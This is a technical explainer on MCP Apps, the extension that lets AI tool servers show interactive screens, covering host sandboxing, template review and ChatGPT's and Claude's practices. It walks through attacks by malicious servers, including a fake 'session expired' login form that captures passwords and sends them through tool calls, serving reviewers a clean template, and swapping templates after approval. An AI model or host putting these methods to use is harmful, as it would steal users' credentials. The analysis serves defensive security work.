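# Interactive Screens from AI Tool Servers: Sandboxing, Breakout into a Developer's Files, and Fake Login Panels

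## Tool servers, hosts and the browser rules that separate them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside programs and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since built it into their own products. A tool server is a program that offers functions or data through MCP. Under the original standard, tool servers returned data, mostly text. Since January 2026, an official extension called MCP Apps has also let them return interactive screens, such as forms, dashboards or maps, which the assistant's application displays inside the conversation.

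An interactive screen, called a view, is a web page with its own scripts. The tool server's operator supplies it, but it runs inside an application that people trust with their private conversations and, in a code editor, their source files. The application therefore has to confine the view. MCP Apps does this with almost the same methods that browsers have used for decades to confine untrusted code.

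### Assistant, host and server

The assistant is a language model that produces text, including requests to use a tool, but has no outside connection of its own. The host is the application the user sees, such as the ChatGPT website or the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). It runs the assistant, connects to tool servers, carries messages between them and the assistant, and displays the results.

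Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates the order of events with a weather query. The host asks the server for a list of its tools, and for each one the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs (here "weather_current", which takes a location and a choice of temperature units). The host adds these to a single register of tools from all connected servers, which the model can use during the conversation. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model picks the tool and fills in the inputs, the host sends the call, and the server returns a line of text: 68°F, partly cloudy, light winds from the west. The messages between host and server follow JSON-RPC, a format in which every request gives the name of a method and its parameters. Because the messages have a known format, a program can easily log or refuse them.

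The server never deals with the model directly. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, makes the host responsible for permissions, security policy and the user's consent, and requires a separate connection for each server. One of its design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The weather server gets only a city and a unit, while the rest of the chat stays with the host. Each host's programmers have to implement these rules, so two hosts that both support MCP can protect their users to quite different degrees.

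Where the server runs also matters. A local server is a program on the user's machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. One example is the filesystem server that Claude Desktop can launch to work with a user's files. A remote server runs elsewhere, usually serves many users at once, and is reached over the network. Sentry, which collects error reports from software, operates one on its own platform.

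A malicious author could gain more from a screen if the server is remote. A local server ordinarily runs with the user's own permissions, so its author can already read the user's files and has little reason to try to do so through a screen. A remote server has no code on the user's machine until it supplies a screen. The screen's scripts then run on that machine, and only the host's restrictions on the screen keep them from accessing what a local program could.

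### What a browser keeps apart

Browsers sort pages by origin, the combination of scheme, domain and port in a page's address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of two pages on one domain, the first fetched over http and the second over https. Their schemes and default ports (80 and 443) differ, so the browser treats them as two origins and blocks scripts in one from reading the contents of the other.

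That refusal is the same-origin policy. The *Same-Origin Policy* chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 computer security textbook gives the example of a user who has Gmail open alongside a malicious website. Without the policy, a script on the malicious page could read the user's mail or send messages under the user's name. W3C cautions that "there is no single same-origin policy", since the details vary from one browser function to another. The common aim is to let people visit sites they do not trust without those sites interfering with their use of honest ones.

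An iframe is a web page embedded inside another web page. For example, a restaurant's website often shows its location by embedding a map company's page in a rectangle on its own page. The two pages have different origins, so neither can read the other. The visitor, however, sees one continuous page with hardly any sign of the boundary between them, and the address bar shows only the restaurant's address.

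An embedded page on a separate origin can still, for example, open new windows or, in some circumstances, send the whole tab to another address. HTML's sandbox attribute blocks these actions by default. An iframe with an empty sandbox attribute cannot run scripts, submit forms or open windows, and the embedding page can restore abilities one at a time by name. With only "allow-scripts" restored, a chart can redraw itself when the user moves a slider, but a link inside it cannot open a pop-up or replace the page around it.

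A content security policy (CSP) is a list of rules that sets which scripts a page may run and which addresses it may load from or connect to. MCP Community's *MCP Apps in Practice* (2026), an unofficial technical note, gives the example of a clock page that tries to load a charting script from an outside address. The policy for views denies by default, so the browser blocks the script unless the server has declared that address beforehand. If the script is blocked, the user may see a blank frame.

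Under these rules alone, an embedded page could do little more than display its own content. The browser function postMessage lets it communicate with the page around it. A script in one page passes data to the browser, which delivers it to the other page along with the sender's origin, and the receiving page's script determines what happens next. For example, if a visitor clicks a branch on the restaurant's map, the map can post the branch's name and the restaurant's page can show that branch's opening hours, without either page reading the other's contents.

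In MCP Apps, the host puts the view in a sandboxed iframe. According to the Model Context Protocol project's overview of the extension, the view cannot read the host page's contents, cookies or local storage, navigate that page to another address, or run scripts in it. The view and host communicate only through postMessage, using JSON-RPC messages.

### From text to screens

The demand for interactive screens came from the limits of text. In the Model Context Protocol proposal of 21 November 2025, the maintainers described a server that returns chart data. Every host's developers had to write their own code to draw the chart, and the work grew with each new kind of data. A database tool might return hundreds of rows, and users had to send another prompt each time they wanted to sort them, filter them or look more closely at one.

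Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef had already created MCP-UI, an open-source project that lets a server supply an interface the same way it supplies any other resource. Its adopters included Postman, Shopify and Hugging Face. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026), which covers a conference keynote by the two developers, describes a mixed early reception, in which the idea struggled to attract interest at an early summit. Four days later, in October 2025, OpenAI released its Apps SDK, a kit for building interactive applications inside ChatGPT with MCP underneath, and interest picked up quickly.

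Now there were several ways of doing the same thing. Server developers had to maintain a separate adapter for each host, and the documentation for the Model Context Protocol project's own development kit adds that security models varied too. So MCP maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the November proposal together with the creators of MCP-UI. They kept it narrow. Views would be HTML pages in sandboxed iframes, partly because every browser can display HTML and partly because engineers understand its security model well; pages at external addresses and native interface elements would have to wait. The Model Context Protocol proposal text refers to "potentially untrusted MCP servers" and sets out four protections against them:

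- the sandboxed iframe itself;
- templates (the HTML of a view before any data goes in) that a host can review before displaying them;
- messages in a form the host can log;
- the option for hosts to require the user's approval when a view starts a tool call.

The extension, the first official one for MCP, came out on 26 January 2026. The Model Context Protocol release announcement described it as "running code you didn't write within your MCP host" and advised users to vet servers thoroughly before connecting them. Claude and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, supported it that day, and ChatGPT was to follow within the week. Microsoft's *Giving Agents a Visual Voice* (Kirschner and Peet, 2026) introduced VS Code as the first major AI code editor with full support, initially in its daily test build.

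The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 mainly redesigned the protocol so that each request carries everything the server needs to process it, but it also set up a formal framework for extensions. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that capabilities such as MCP Apps can now have their own version numbers outside the core specification. Support for MCP Apps remains optional for both servers and hosts, and a tool should still work and return text if the host does not draw views. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits, but that figure covers the whole protocol and can't be used to estimate how many servers supply screens.

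In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, an official list that volunteers maintain, had eleven entries with MCP Apps support: Claude on the web, Claude on the desktop, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, VS Code with GitHub Copilot, the code editor Cursor, Goose, PostHog Code, Postman, MCPJam and Archestra.AI. By December the Model Context Protocol site had rearranged the list, separating the applications people use directly from developer tools, programming frameworks and gateways. The list includes both chat sites that run in a browser tab and desktop programs that have access to a developer's files, a difference that matters if a view escapes its sandbox.

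Support also varies between hosts, and MCP Community advises developers to test each one separately. Still, the standard has largely achieved its purpose. Anthropic's *Building cross-platform MCP Apps* says that a single codebase can serve both Claude and ChatGPT if developers account for some differences between the platforms. A dishonest developer can also use one codebase to reach users of both.

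### Reach, requests and belief

Whether a view is safe depends on three questions that are easy to run together.

The container limits what the view's code can reach, including files, cookies, the surrounding page and network addresses. It consists of the iframe or iframes, the separate origin, the sandbox restrictions and the content security policy. The project's overview of MCP Apps promises that views cannot "escape their container" and concludes that hosts can safely display them without completely trusting the server's author. The promise fairly describes what the sandbox is designed to do, but the conclusion is too broad because safety depends on more than what the code can reach.

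A view can also ask the host to call tools, open links in the user's browser, send messages into the conversation and add to the information the model works from. The overview mentions a view that asks the host to schedule a meeting. The view has no access to the user's calendar, but the host may, and with the user's consent it can pass the request to whichever calendar service the user has connected. A fully contained view can therefore still cause a change in someone's calendar. A stronger sandbox would not prevent this, because the request goes through a permitted channel. The outcome depends on what the host allows and when it requires the user's approval.

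The container restricts a view's code but not its appearance, so a view can still mislead the user. It can show any logo, typeface or button inside its rectangle. Supporters of the extension consider this an advantage. The Agentic AI Foundation complains that plain text strips a product of the branding that users "recognize and trust", and praises views as "branded, familiar, and alive". This is a real gain for an honest company, but a browser cannot check that a logo belongs to the party displaying it.

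A harmful view can differ very little from a useful one. In a launch demonstration that Kirschner and Peet describe, a developer asks an agent for a login form in the company's own design, and the tool server of Storybook, a workshop for interface components, returns a working preview in the chat panel. The developer knows what the form is. Suppose instead that a server for comparing flight prices returns much the same form, in the host's colours, under the words "Your session has expired". This view passes the test of reach because it has opened no file, read no cookie and left the surrounding page alone, but it fails the test of belief because the user takes the form for the host's own and types in a password. The view's script can read that password without breaking any browser rule, since a page may always read its own fields. If the host lets the view call its server's tools, the script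 can then send the password to the server as input to an ordinary tool call.

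## How a server's screen reaches the user, and what can be reviewed beforehand

Bugdesk is an invented company that runs an issue tracker, where software teams record bugs and decide who will fix each one. One of the tools on its remote tool server opens a form for assigning a bug to a developer. A team leader who has connected the server to her assistant types, "Who can take bug 4127?" Before the form appears, the host and the server exchange messages in a set order, and at some of these steps the host can inspect what it is about to display.

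*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the specification for MCP Apps, defines the rules for this exchange. In November the Agentic AI Foundation still listed the January release as the stable version on the site for the extension's development kit. Work on a draft has continued alongside that release, and the April 2026 draft describes the steps in detail.

### From the tool list to the form

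The host and server must first establish that both support screens. Until July 2026, the host declared its support once, in an opening "initialize" request. The July revision of the protocol removed that exchange. Under the new rules, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the host states its capabilities in every request, and a server describes its own when a host sends it a "server/discover" request. To declare support for MCP Apps, the host gives the extension's identifier, io.modelcontextprotocol/ui, and the type of page it can draw, text/html;profile=mcp-app.

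Servers are supposed to check this declaration before they offer tools with screens, but in practice they may not do so. MCP Community tested a server built with the official Python kit and found that the server returned the same tool list, including screens, whether or not the client had declared support. Clients without support then have to rely on the tool's text answer.

The host then requests the list of tools, and Bugdesk's reply includes this entry:

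```json
{
  "name": "open_assignment_form",
  "description": "Show a form for assigning a bug to a developer",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "bugId": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "_meta": {
    "ui": { "resourceUri": "ui://bugdesk/assign-form" }
  }
}
```

Without the "_meta" part this would be an ordinary tool. The "resourceUri" inside it is the address of the template, the form's HTML before any bug has been filled in. A browser cannot open an address that begins with ui://. The host has to request the page from Bugdesk's server, with a message named "resources/read". It may do so as soon as it has the tool list, or wait until the model uses the tool. Bugdesk replies:

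```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
  "cacheScope": "public",
  "contents": [{
    "uri": "ui://bugdesk/assign-form",
    "mimeType": "text/html;profile=mcp-app",
    "text": "<!DOCTYPE html><html>...form and script...</html>",
    "_meta": {
      "ui": {
        "csp": { "resourceDomains": ["https://photos.bugdesk.example"] }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The "ttlMs" value sets how long the host can treat its copy as fresh, here an hour, and "public" lets shared intermediaries store the page too. The July revision made both fields compulsory. Under "csp", Bugdesk declares the one outside address the form needs, for photographs of the team's developers, and the host turns this into rules for the browser. The page type also has to be exact. If Bugdesk labelled the page as plain text/html, the team leader would get a text answer with no form and no error message.

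The model then chooses the tool and fills in the bug number. The host can draw the template in a sandboxed iframe while it sends the call to Bugdesk. The form's script sends the host a "ui/initialize" request, which lists the display modes the form supports, such as inline or full screen. Despite the similar name, this handshake between view and host is separate from the one that the July revision removed. Model Context Protocol's *Migrating from ext-apps 1.x to 2.x* says the messages between view and host are "byte-identical" in the kit's new version.

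The host's reply can include the user's language and time zone, the available space, the light or dark theme, and the host's colours and fonts. ChatGPT has supplied these style values since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, so that apps can match its appearance. The values would make a fake form blend into the conversation as well as a legitimate one. The view then confirms that it is ready, and the host must not send it any other request or notification before that.

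Once the view is ready, the host sends it the tool's input, in this case the bug number. A host may also send partial input while the model is still writing it, so a chart or drawing can appear gradually. For tools that need the user's approval, ChatGPT used to place the input in the page's initial data. Since May, it has sent the input as a separate message after approval.

Bugdesk's server meanwhile looks up the bug and returns a result, which the host forwards to the view:

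```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Bug 4127 has no owner. Two developers are free."
  }],
  "structuredContent": {
    "title": "Export crashes on empty file",
    "developers": [
      { "id": "d17", "name": "Mina Okafor", "openBugs": 3 },
      { "id": "d22", "name": "Tom Reyes", "openBugs": 5 }
    ]
  },
  "_meta": { "editToken": "c81f" }
}
```

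The view gets all of this, but the model is meant to get only the text under "content". "structuredContent" is used to draw the form, and "_meta" holds extra details such as the edit token, an invented code that the view must return to Bugdesk's server when the user saves. This split keeps long tables of data out of the model's limited working context.

| Data | View | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool input (the bug number) | Yes | Yes, the model wrote it |
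| "content" in the result | Yes | Yes |
| "structuredContent" in the result | Yes | Not by the recommended practice |
| "_meta" in the result | Yes | Not by the recommended practice |
| What the user types or clicks in the form | Yes | Only if the view passes it on |

Salomon and colleagues recommend the division as a best practice but do not require hosts to follow it, so a server's author cannot rely on it to keep a secret from the model. The division also has a security drawback, because a model that has read only the result's text cannot warn the user about a mismatch if that text describes two free developers while the structured data makes the view display a password request.

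The team leader picks Mina Okafor and clicks "Assign". The form's script asks the host to call a second Bugdesk tool, "save_assignment". Bugdesk has restricted this tool to views, so the host must leave it out of the list of tools it gives the model. The host can ask the user for approval, refuse, or forward the call. If it forwards the call, the answer goes back to the form. The model does not automatically receive the new assignment, but the view can send the host a note for the model's next turn.

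When the form is no longer needed, the host sends the view a teardown message. The host should wait for a reply before removing the frame, so that the view can save unfinished work. The view can also request the teardown, for instance when the user clicks "Done".

### Why the template comes first

In MCP-UI, the earlier open-source project, a server put the page inside the tool result. Under that design, Bugdesk could have written a new page for every bug, with the title and the developers' names already in the HTML. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that this is more convenient for server developers, but they chose to require a template that the tool declares in advance, because embedded pages fell short on performance and were difficult to review.

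Keeping the template separate from the results improves performance. If the team leader assigns twenty bugs in a morning, the host fetches one template and receives twenty small results. It can also fetch the template before anyone uses the tool, so the form appears sooner. The designers considered a compromise in which servers would declare templates in advance but tools would name one only in their results. They put it off because the host would not know early enough which template to load.

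Templates are easier to review because the host has a fixed page to examine. The draft suggests that hosts look through the HTML for obvious malicious patterns, warn users about suspicious content and compute a hash of each template. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes the hash. A host can use hashes to keep an allowlist of templates it will draw or a blocklist of templates it will refuse. Neither list would work well with embedded pages, because the pages for bugs 4127 and 4128 would differ and the host would get a new hash every time.

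The same concern about review was one reason for leaving out pages at external web addresses. These pages are among the easiest for a company to offer because it can reuse an existing application, but their content stays on the company's own website.

The draft requires hosts to use a sandboxed iframe but only suggests the review measures. It says that hosts receive templates "during connection setup", but at that point a host receives a list of tools with the templates' addresses. It gets the HTML then only if its programmers have chosen to fetch every template early, which the draft allows but does not require. A host still complies if it fetches Bugdesk's page when the model uses the tool and displays it without inspecting it.

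### What an approved template leaves open

Proponents of MCP Apps nevertheless cite advance review as a security benefit. When announcing the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that hosts can review templates "before anything runs". WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software to businesses, went further, claiming that declaring templates in advance prevents a malicious server from serving different content from what the host first approved.

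Reviewing a screen beforehand does not guarantee that users will see the same one. Bugdesk's tool names an address, and the server decides what to return each time a host requests it. Under the same ui:// address, the server could return an honest form on Monday and a dishonest one on Tuesday, or send the honest form to a reviewer and the dishonest one to a customer on the same day. The "ttlMs" value does not prevent this, because the server sets it and it is only a hint about freshness.

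A host can stop the swap by hashing the page just before drawing it and comparing the result with the hash of the approved page. If they differ, the host can refuse to draw the page or send it for a new review. The check has to use an allowlist because an attacker can evade a blocklist by adding a space to the HTML, which changes the hash but not what the user sees. However, an allowlist also requires honest developers to get new approval even for correcting a spelling mistake.

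Even if the host does all this and Bugdesk's template never changes, the form can still change, because the template displays data that arrives later. Bugdesk's customers might record different things about their bugs, which would give the company a good reason to write a template that builds its fields from a list in the tool result. That list would normally contain fields such as "Developer" and "Due date", but a malicious server could include "Password" without changing the template's hash.

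A host could check each result against the tool's output schema, which declares the form the results will take. But a schema that only requires labels to be text would accept both "Password" and "Due date". A schema that lists every permitted label would catch a fraudulent one, but the developer could then just as well write the labels into the template. A reviewer can also reject templates that build their own fields from data, though this would rule out many useful templates.

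The data can contain code. The default content security policy allows scripts written directly in the page, because single-file templates need them. A short script in an approved template can therefore take text from a tool result, add it to the page as a new script and run it. A reviewer would probably notice this in a ten-line template, but it is much harder to find in the bundle of compressed code that modern interface frameworks produce. The official build guide recommends packing everything into one such file.

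Outside addresses create a similar problem. Bugdesk declared photos.bugdesk.example so that the form could show photographs, but the draft has a single list for images, scripts, stylesheets, fonts and media, so Bugdesk can also load scripts from that address. If the approved template loads one, Bugdesk can later replace the script file without changing the template. Web developers can partly address this by writing the script's hash into the HTML so that the browser refuses a changed file, but the draft does not require it. A reviewer who wants to be sure of the code has to insist on a template that declares no outside addresses, and must still check what the template does with its data.

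Even the declaration of outside addresses can change between review and display. A server can attach this security metadata both to the entry in its resource list, which a host can examine at connection, and to the page itself, which the host gets when it reads the template. If both are present, the page's metadata takes precedence. This has a legitimate use, since Bugdesk might store each customer's photographs at a different address and can determine the right one only when that customer opens the form. But a malicious server could list no outside addresses at connection, then add an address for collecting stolen data when the host reads the page. A hash of the HTML would not reveal the change, because the metadata is outside the HTML.

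This gap is easier to close than the others. The draft lets hosts set stricter limits than the server declares, so a host can accept only the addresses the server listed at connection, or ask the user before accepting new ones. It also advises hosts to log each view's policy and to warn users when a view needs an outside address. The log helps someone investigating an incident, but a warning that a bug form needs to contact photos.bugdesk.example is unlikely to help the team leader, who cannot judge whether the address is safe.

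### What ChatGPT and Claude review

For a time, ChatGPT came close to the protection that WorkOS described. OpenAI explained in a developer forum post, *Widget updates no longer require an update submission*, that it used to store a view's HTML when a developer submitted an app and serve users entirely from that copy. If Bugdesk had later changed its HTML, the change would not have reached users. But tool calls still went to the live server, according to an OpenAI reply in another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, so the stored template displayed new data that OpenAI had not reviewed.

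Developers found the arrangement difficult because OpenAI's documentation told them to give a template a new address whenever they changed it, but the published app was tied to the address OpenAI had approved. In the thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, one developer pointed out that a team would have to run the approved version alongside the one awaiting approval. Another ran the same server for several platforms and expected "an enormous pain" if every fix needed a new submission. OpenAI confirmed that templates were part of the reviewed version and that developers had to keep the old address working until OpenAI approved the new one.

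The company then loosened the rule, around 28 April 2026 according to a developer's post titled *Published Apps SDK widget updates / CSP behavior inconsistent after redeploy*. OpenAI still reviews views for quality at submission, but developers can change them afterwards without submitting again. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* sets out the current treatment of plugins, the packages in which it now distributes tool servers to the public:

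| Change by the developer | When users get it |
|---|---|
| New data in tool results | As soon as the server returns it |
| New HTML at the same ui:// address | After deployment, though ChatGPT may show its old copy for up to an hour |
| New tool description or input schema | After automated checks; the old definition stays in use until then |
| New outside addresses in the content security policy | After automated checks |
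| New domain for the server | Only after OpenAI approves a new plugin and the developer publishes it |

OpenAI thus reviews changes to the descriptions the model reads more strictly than changes to the page the user sees. It periodically fetches each server's tools, compares them with the published definitions and withholds changes that have not passed review. For HTML, it asks only that the new page remain compatible with the published version, which keeps the app working but has little bearing on whether the page misleads the user.

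This order of priorities has some justification. A misleading tool description can influence the model's behaviour anywhere in a conversation, while the container limits what a changed page can reach. New outside addresses must also pass the checks, so a server cannot quietly give its view a new place to send data. Fast updates can improve security too, because a developer who finds a flaw in a form can fix it the same day. But none of this protects the team leader if a form becomes a request for her password an hour after Bugdesk changes it.

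Even the review at submission has a weak point when a server requires users to sign in. OpenAI needs a demonstration account that works without a second sign-in step, such as a code sent by text message, so that reviewers can get in. A dishonest developer then knows which account the reviewers use and can program the server to return a legitimate form to that account and a different one to everyone else.

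Store review does make fraud riskier. A developer has to verify a personal or business identity with OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI can investigate users' reports and remove a plugin at any time. Bugdesk's owners would risk their reputations and their access to ChatGPT's users, which is a strong deterrent for an established company. It is a weaker deterrent for someone who has bought a small company's verified account or broken into an honest developer's server. Removal also comes after the first victims have typed in their passwords.

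Anthropic runs its own directory for Claude and automatically scans each server when a developer submits it. Its directory policy also provides for "initial and ongoing reviews". Repeated review is the right answer to a server that changes after approval, but longer gaps between checks expose more users. Submissions with views must also include three to five screenshots for the directory listing. These help users decide whether they want the app, but they are not evidence of what it will display later, since the developer makes them.

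Both companies also let people connect servers that are not in any directory. OpenAI directs developers to this route for private use or use within one workspace. A company's internal tools often use it, as would a malicious server whose operator persuades people to paste in its address. Anthropic can mark a view from such a server "Unverified". The label is useful because the host supplies it, but it means only that the server has not gone through the directory, so a company's own payroll form and a criminal's copy of it would both carry it.

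Some of these rules may still change. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Working Group Charter* of May 2026 lists a formal security model and an official validator for apps and hosts as work in progress. A plan to handle "dynamic resource content", meaning templates whose content varies, is at an earlier stage. It would give developers back some of the convenience of embedded pages, but it would also make hashes less useful, because a host cannot recognise an approved page by its hash if the page is meant to change each time.

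## How the container is built: separate origins, two nested frames and a content policy

The host's programmers cannot be certain what Bugdesk's form will contain when the team leader opens it, so they need a container that would confine even a hostile page. In ChatGPT and Claude, this container is two iframes, one inside the other. *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Two Iframes* (Barthelet, 2026) explains the second frame by trying simpler designs and showing where each one fails. Frédéric Barthelet is the technical head of Alpic, a company that hosts tool servers.

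### Why a single frame falls short

The host already has Bugdesk's HTML as text. The simplest way to display it is to put it in an iframe using the "srcdoc" attribute, which takes a page's HTML instead of its address. This iframe has the same origin as the page around it and inherits that page's content security policy. ChatGPT's policy lets a script run only if it carries a code that OpenAI's server generates for each request. Bugdesk's script doesn't have one, so the browser would block it and the "Assign" button would do nothing. OpenAI could loosen its policy, but Bugdesk's script would then run with ChatGPT's origin, so it could read whatever ChatGPT keeps in the browser's local storage and send it to Bugdesk.

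The sandbox attribute cuts off this access by giving the form an opaque origin. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the standard that defines HTML, describes this as an internal value that browsers write out as "null". It matches no other page's origin, so the form can't read ChatGPT's data. But browsers keep cookies, local storage and databases separate for each origin, so the form also loses its own storage. If the team leader closed a half-finished form, the browser would have nowhere to keep her draft. Bugdesk's data service would receive requests from "null" and could not tell its own form from any other sandboxed page. On ChatGPT, the script would still lack its code, because the frame inherits the site's policy even when sandboxed. A host with a looser policy could accept these losses for a simple form that saves everything through the host, but many web applications depend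 on storage.

The sandbox keyword "allow-same-origin" restores access to storage by giving the frame's page the origin it would have had without the sandbox, which is not necessarily the origin of the surrounding page. For a page loaded through srcdoc, however, it is the host's origin, which brings back the original problem. WHATWG's *The iframe element* warns against combining this keyword with "allow-scripts" when the two pages have the same origin. A script in such a frame can reach the surrounding page, delete the sandbox attribute from its own iframe and reload itself. Browsers apply the attribute when a page loads, so the reloaded page would have no sandbox.

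The host could instead load the form from Bugdesk's website, which has its own origin. But ChatGPT's policy also lists the addresses that may appear in its frames, so OpenAI would have to add every developer's domain to the list. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 122 apps in ChatGPT's directory in December 2025 and 888 by May 2026. Loading forms from developers' websites would also bring back the problem of reviewing external pages.

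A host can shorten the list to one entry by serving views from a separate domain. A program on that domain would fetch Bugdesk's HTML from the tool server and send it to the browser under the host's own address. Barthelet accepts that this works, but the host then has to run a service that delivers other companies' code for every view. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford that more easily than the developers of a small chat application.

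### An outer loader and an inner view

The two-frame design keeps the separate domain but not the service. The outer frame loads a small fixed page, the loader, from a domain that the host controls but does not use for its own interface. The host sends Bugdesk's HTML to the loader in a message, and the loader puts it into an inner frame through srcdoc. The form inherits an origin as before, but this time from the loader. With invented addresses, the result looks like this:

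```
Host page         https://chat.example
└─ Outer frame    https://bugdesk-7f3a.chat-views.example   (loader)
   └─ Inner frame same origin as the loader                 (Bugdesk's form)
```

The form can now store data and run scripts, but the same-origin policy prevents it from accessing chat.example. Every view uses the same loader file, so an ordinary web server can serve that file.

The host should give each app its own subdomain, because views that share an origin could read one another's storage. For Claude, the sample code in the Model Context Protocol developer guide computes the subdomain by taking a SHA-256 hash of the tool server's address and putting its first 32 characters in front of claudemcpcontent.com. Bugdesk's forms therefore keep the same origin from one conversation to the next, and Bugdesk's data service can add that origin to its list of permitted callers. If a developer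 does not ask for a stable origin, hosts typically create a new one for each conversation, so a draft saved in Monday's chat would not be available in Tuesday's. Subdomains separate local storage completely, but Barthelet notes that cookies need additional care because a page can set one for the whole parent domain.

The separate domain also helps if the sandbox is missing. WHATWG recommends serving any potentially hostile file from a separate domain, because an attacker might persuade someone to open the file directly, outside its frame. A file opened this way from the host's main domain would run with the host's origin and no sandbox. The pattern is older than AI assistants, and Barthelet mentions Facebook's app marketplace as an earlier example.

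### What the specification asks of hosts

For hosts that are web pages, Salomon and colleagues make the design compulsory. Their draft sets these rules:

- The outer frame and the host must have different origins.
- The outer frame's sandbox must include "allow-scripts" and "allow-same-origin".
- The loader must load the view under a content security policy that enforces the server's declared addresses, with restrictive defaults if the server has declared none.
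- The loader must forward all messages between host and view, except those whose names begin with "ui/notifications/sandbox-", which the host and loader use between themselves.
- The host must not permit any address that the server has not declared.

The second rule requires the combination that WHATWG warns about, but that combination is safe on the outer frame. The loader has a different origin from the host, so its scripts can't reach the host's page and delete the outer frame's sandbox attribute. A script in the inner frame shares an origin with the loader, so it may be able to delete the inner frame's sandbox attribute, but it would gain little if the outer sandbox is strict. Under WHATWG's rules, the outer frame's restrictions also apply to the inner frame, so if the outer frame forbids pop-ups, the view can't open one even if the inner attribute is deleted. Programmers should therefore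 use the outer frame for any restriction they depend on.

The loader should only relay messages, not make its own requests, and should leave decisions to the host. The draft does not allow views to download files directly, so a view exporting a report has to send the host a request to save it. The draft only recommends limits on processor time and memory, so a view stuck in an endless loop could slow down the user's machine.

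The draft requires two frames only if "the Host is a web page". In its diagram for desktop and native applications, the host draws the view in one iframe, with no loader. The other rules still apply, so a desktop host must use a sandboxed iframe and enforce the declared addresses. However, the draft does not tell desktop hosts to give that frame a separate origin. Many desktop programs build their interfaces from web pages, so their programmers could comply fully with the draft and still recreate the shared-origin problem.

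Some hosts go further than the draft requires. CodeBuddy's documentation for MCP Apps describes a loader page with a different origin from the coding tool's main page. According to Anthropic, Claude on iPhones displays views in a WKWebView, Apple's component for embedding web content in an app. Code editors such as VS Code have their own kind of embedded page, the webview, which has different restrictions and more serious consequences if those restrictions fail.

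### What it means that ChatGPT's two frames share an origin

ChatGPT's outer frame loads the view. Wang and colleagues found that it also holds OpenAI's code that handles the view's requests and passes them to chatgpt.com. The outer frame's address is a subdomain of web-sandbox.oaiusercontent.com, and the inner frame with the developer's code has the same origin. The same-origin policy therefore separates both frames from chatgpt.com but not from each other.

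The HTML standard assumes that pages with the same origin trust each other and have the same authority. Here, the outer frame contains OpenAI's code and the view inside it contains a stranger's. A script in the view could, in principle, change the outer frame's functions or bypass them and send its own messages to chatgpt.com. Wang and colleagues describe the inner frame's sandbox attribute as the remaining separation, but it is weak because a frame that can run scripts and shares its parent's origin can remove the attribute.

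The view still can't read the user's chats or another app's storage, so this is not a breakout. But OpenAI cannot rely on any check that runs only in the outer frame. If the code there refused to forward messages above a certain length, a view could avoid the limit by sending a long message itself. So chatgpt.com has to check the length again and treat everything from the outer frame as though the app's developer had written it. Wang and colleagues' study mostly concerns what apps can do with the requests that chatgpt.com accepts.

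The shared origin also affects where a host should put the content security policy. The official example host used to insert it into the view's HTML as a meta tag, a line at the top of a page that gives the browser instructions. In January 2026, ochafik (2026) changed this because content with the same origin can tamper with such tags. If the tag covers only the inner page, a script there can reach the outer page, the loader, and run code under whatever policy applies to it. The example host's server now sends the policy in an HTTP header with the loader, so it covers the outer frame and the inner frame inherits it. The change came with a warning that the example host was still not hardened for production use.

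Barthelet reports that ChatGPT sets the content policy with a meta tag in the outer frame, where it covers both frames. CodeBuddy's documentation describes a meta tag in the view's HTML. W3C's *Content Security Policy* (2026), a draft on "embedded enforcement", would let a page impose a policy directly on a frame it embeds.

### Bugdesk's policy, line by line

Suppose a new version of Bugdesk's form checks how busy each developer is when the team leader opens it. It now needs two outside addresses, one for photographs and one for workload figures:

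```json
"csp": {
  "connectDomains": ["https://api.bugdesk.example"],
  "resourceDomains": ["https://photos.bugdesk.example"]
}
```

A server can also declare addresses for frames inside the view and a base address for completing the page's relative addresses. Bugdesk needs neither. Using the draft's sample code, the host turns the declaration into a ten-line policy. In it, 'none' matches nothing and 'self' matches the page's own origin, which for the form is the loader's origin.

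| Line of the policy | Effect on the form |
|---|---|
| `default-src 'none'` | Blocks any kind of content that would otherwise have no rule, if browsers apply this fallback to it |
| `script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://photos.bugdesk.example` | Permits scripts written in the page and script files from the loader's origin or the photo address |
| `style-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://photos.bugdesk.example` | Permits styles from the same places |
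| `connect-src 'self' https://api.bugdesk.example` | Lets scripts exchange data with the loader's origin and the workload service |
| `img-src 'self' data: https://photos.bugdesk.example` | Permits photographs, and images stored in the page itself |
| `font-src 'self' https://photos.bugdesk.example` | Permits fonts from the loader's origin or the photo address |
| `media-src 'self' data: https://photos.bugdesk.example` | Permits sound and video from there or from the page itself |
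| `frame-src 'none'` | Blocks outside pages in frames within the form |
| `object-src 'none'` | Blocks plug-ins |
| `base-uri 'self'` | Prevents the page from pointing its relative addresses at an outside site |

The form's script then tries five requests:

| Request | Result | Deciding line |
|---|---|---|
| Show Mina Okafor's photograph from photos.bugdesk.example | Allowed | `img-src` |
| Fetch the workload figures from api.bugdesk.example | Allowed | `connect-src` |
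| Run a script file from photos.bugdesk.example | Allowed | `script-src` |
| Fetch a staff list from photos.bugdesk.example | Blocked | `connect-src` |
| Send the bug's title to collector.example | Blocked | `connect-src` |

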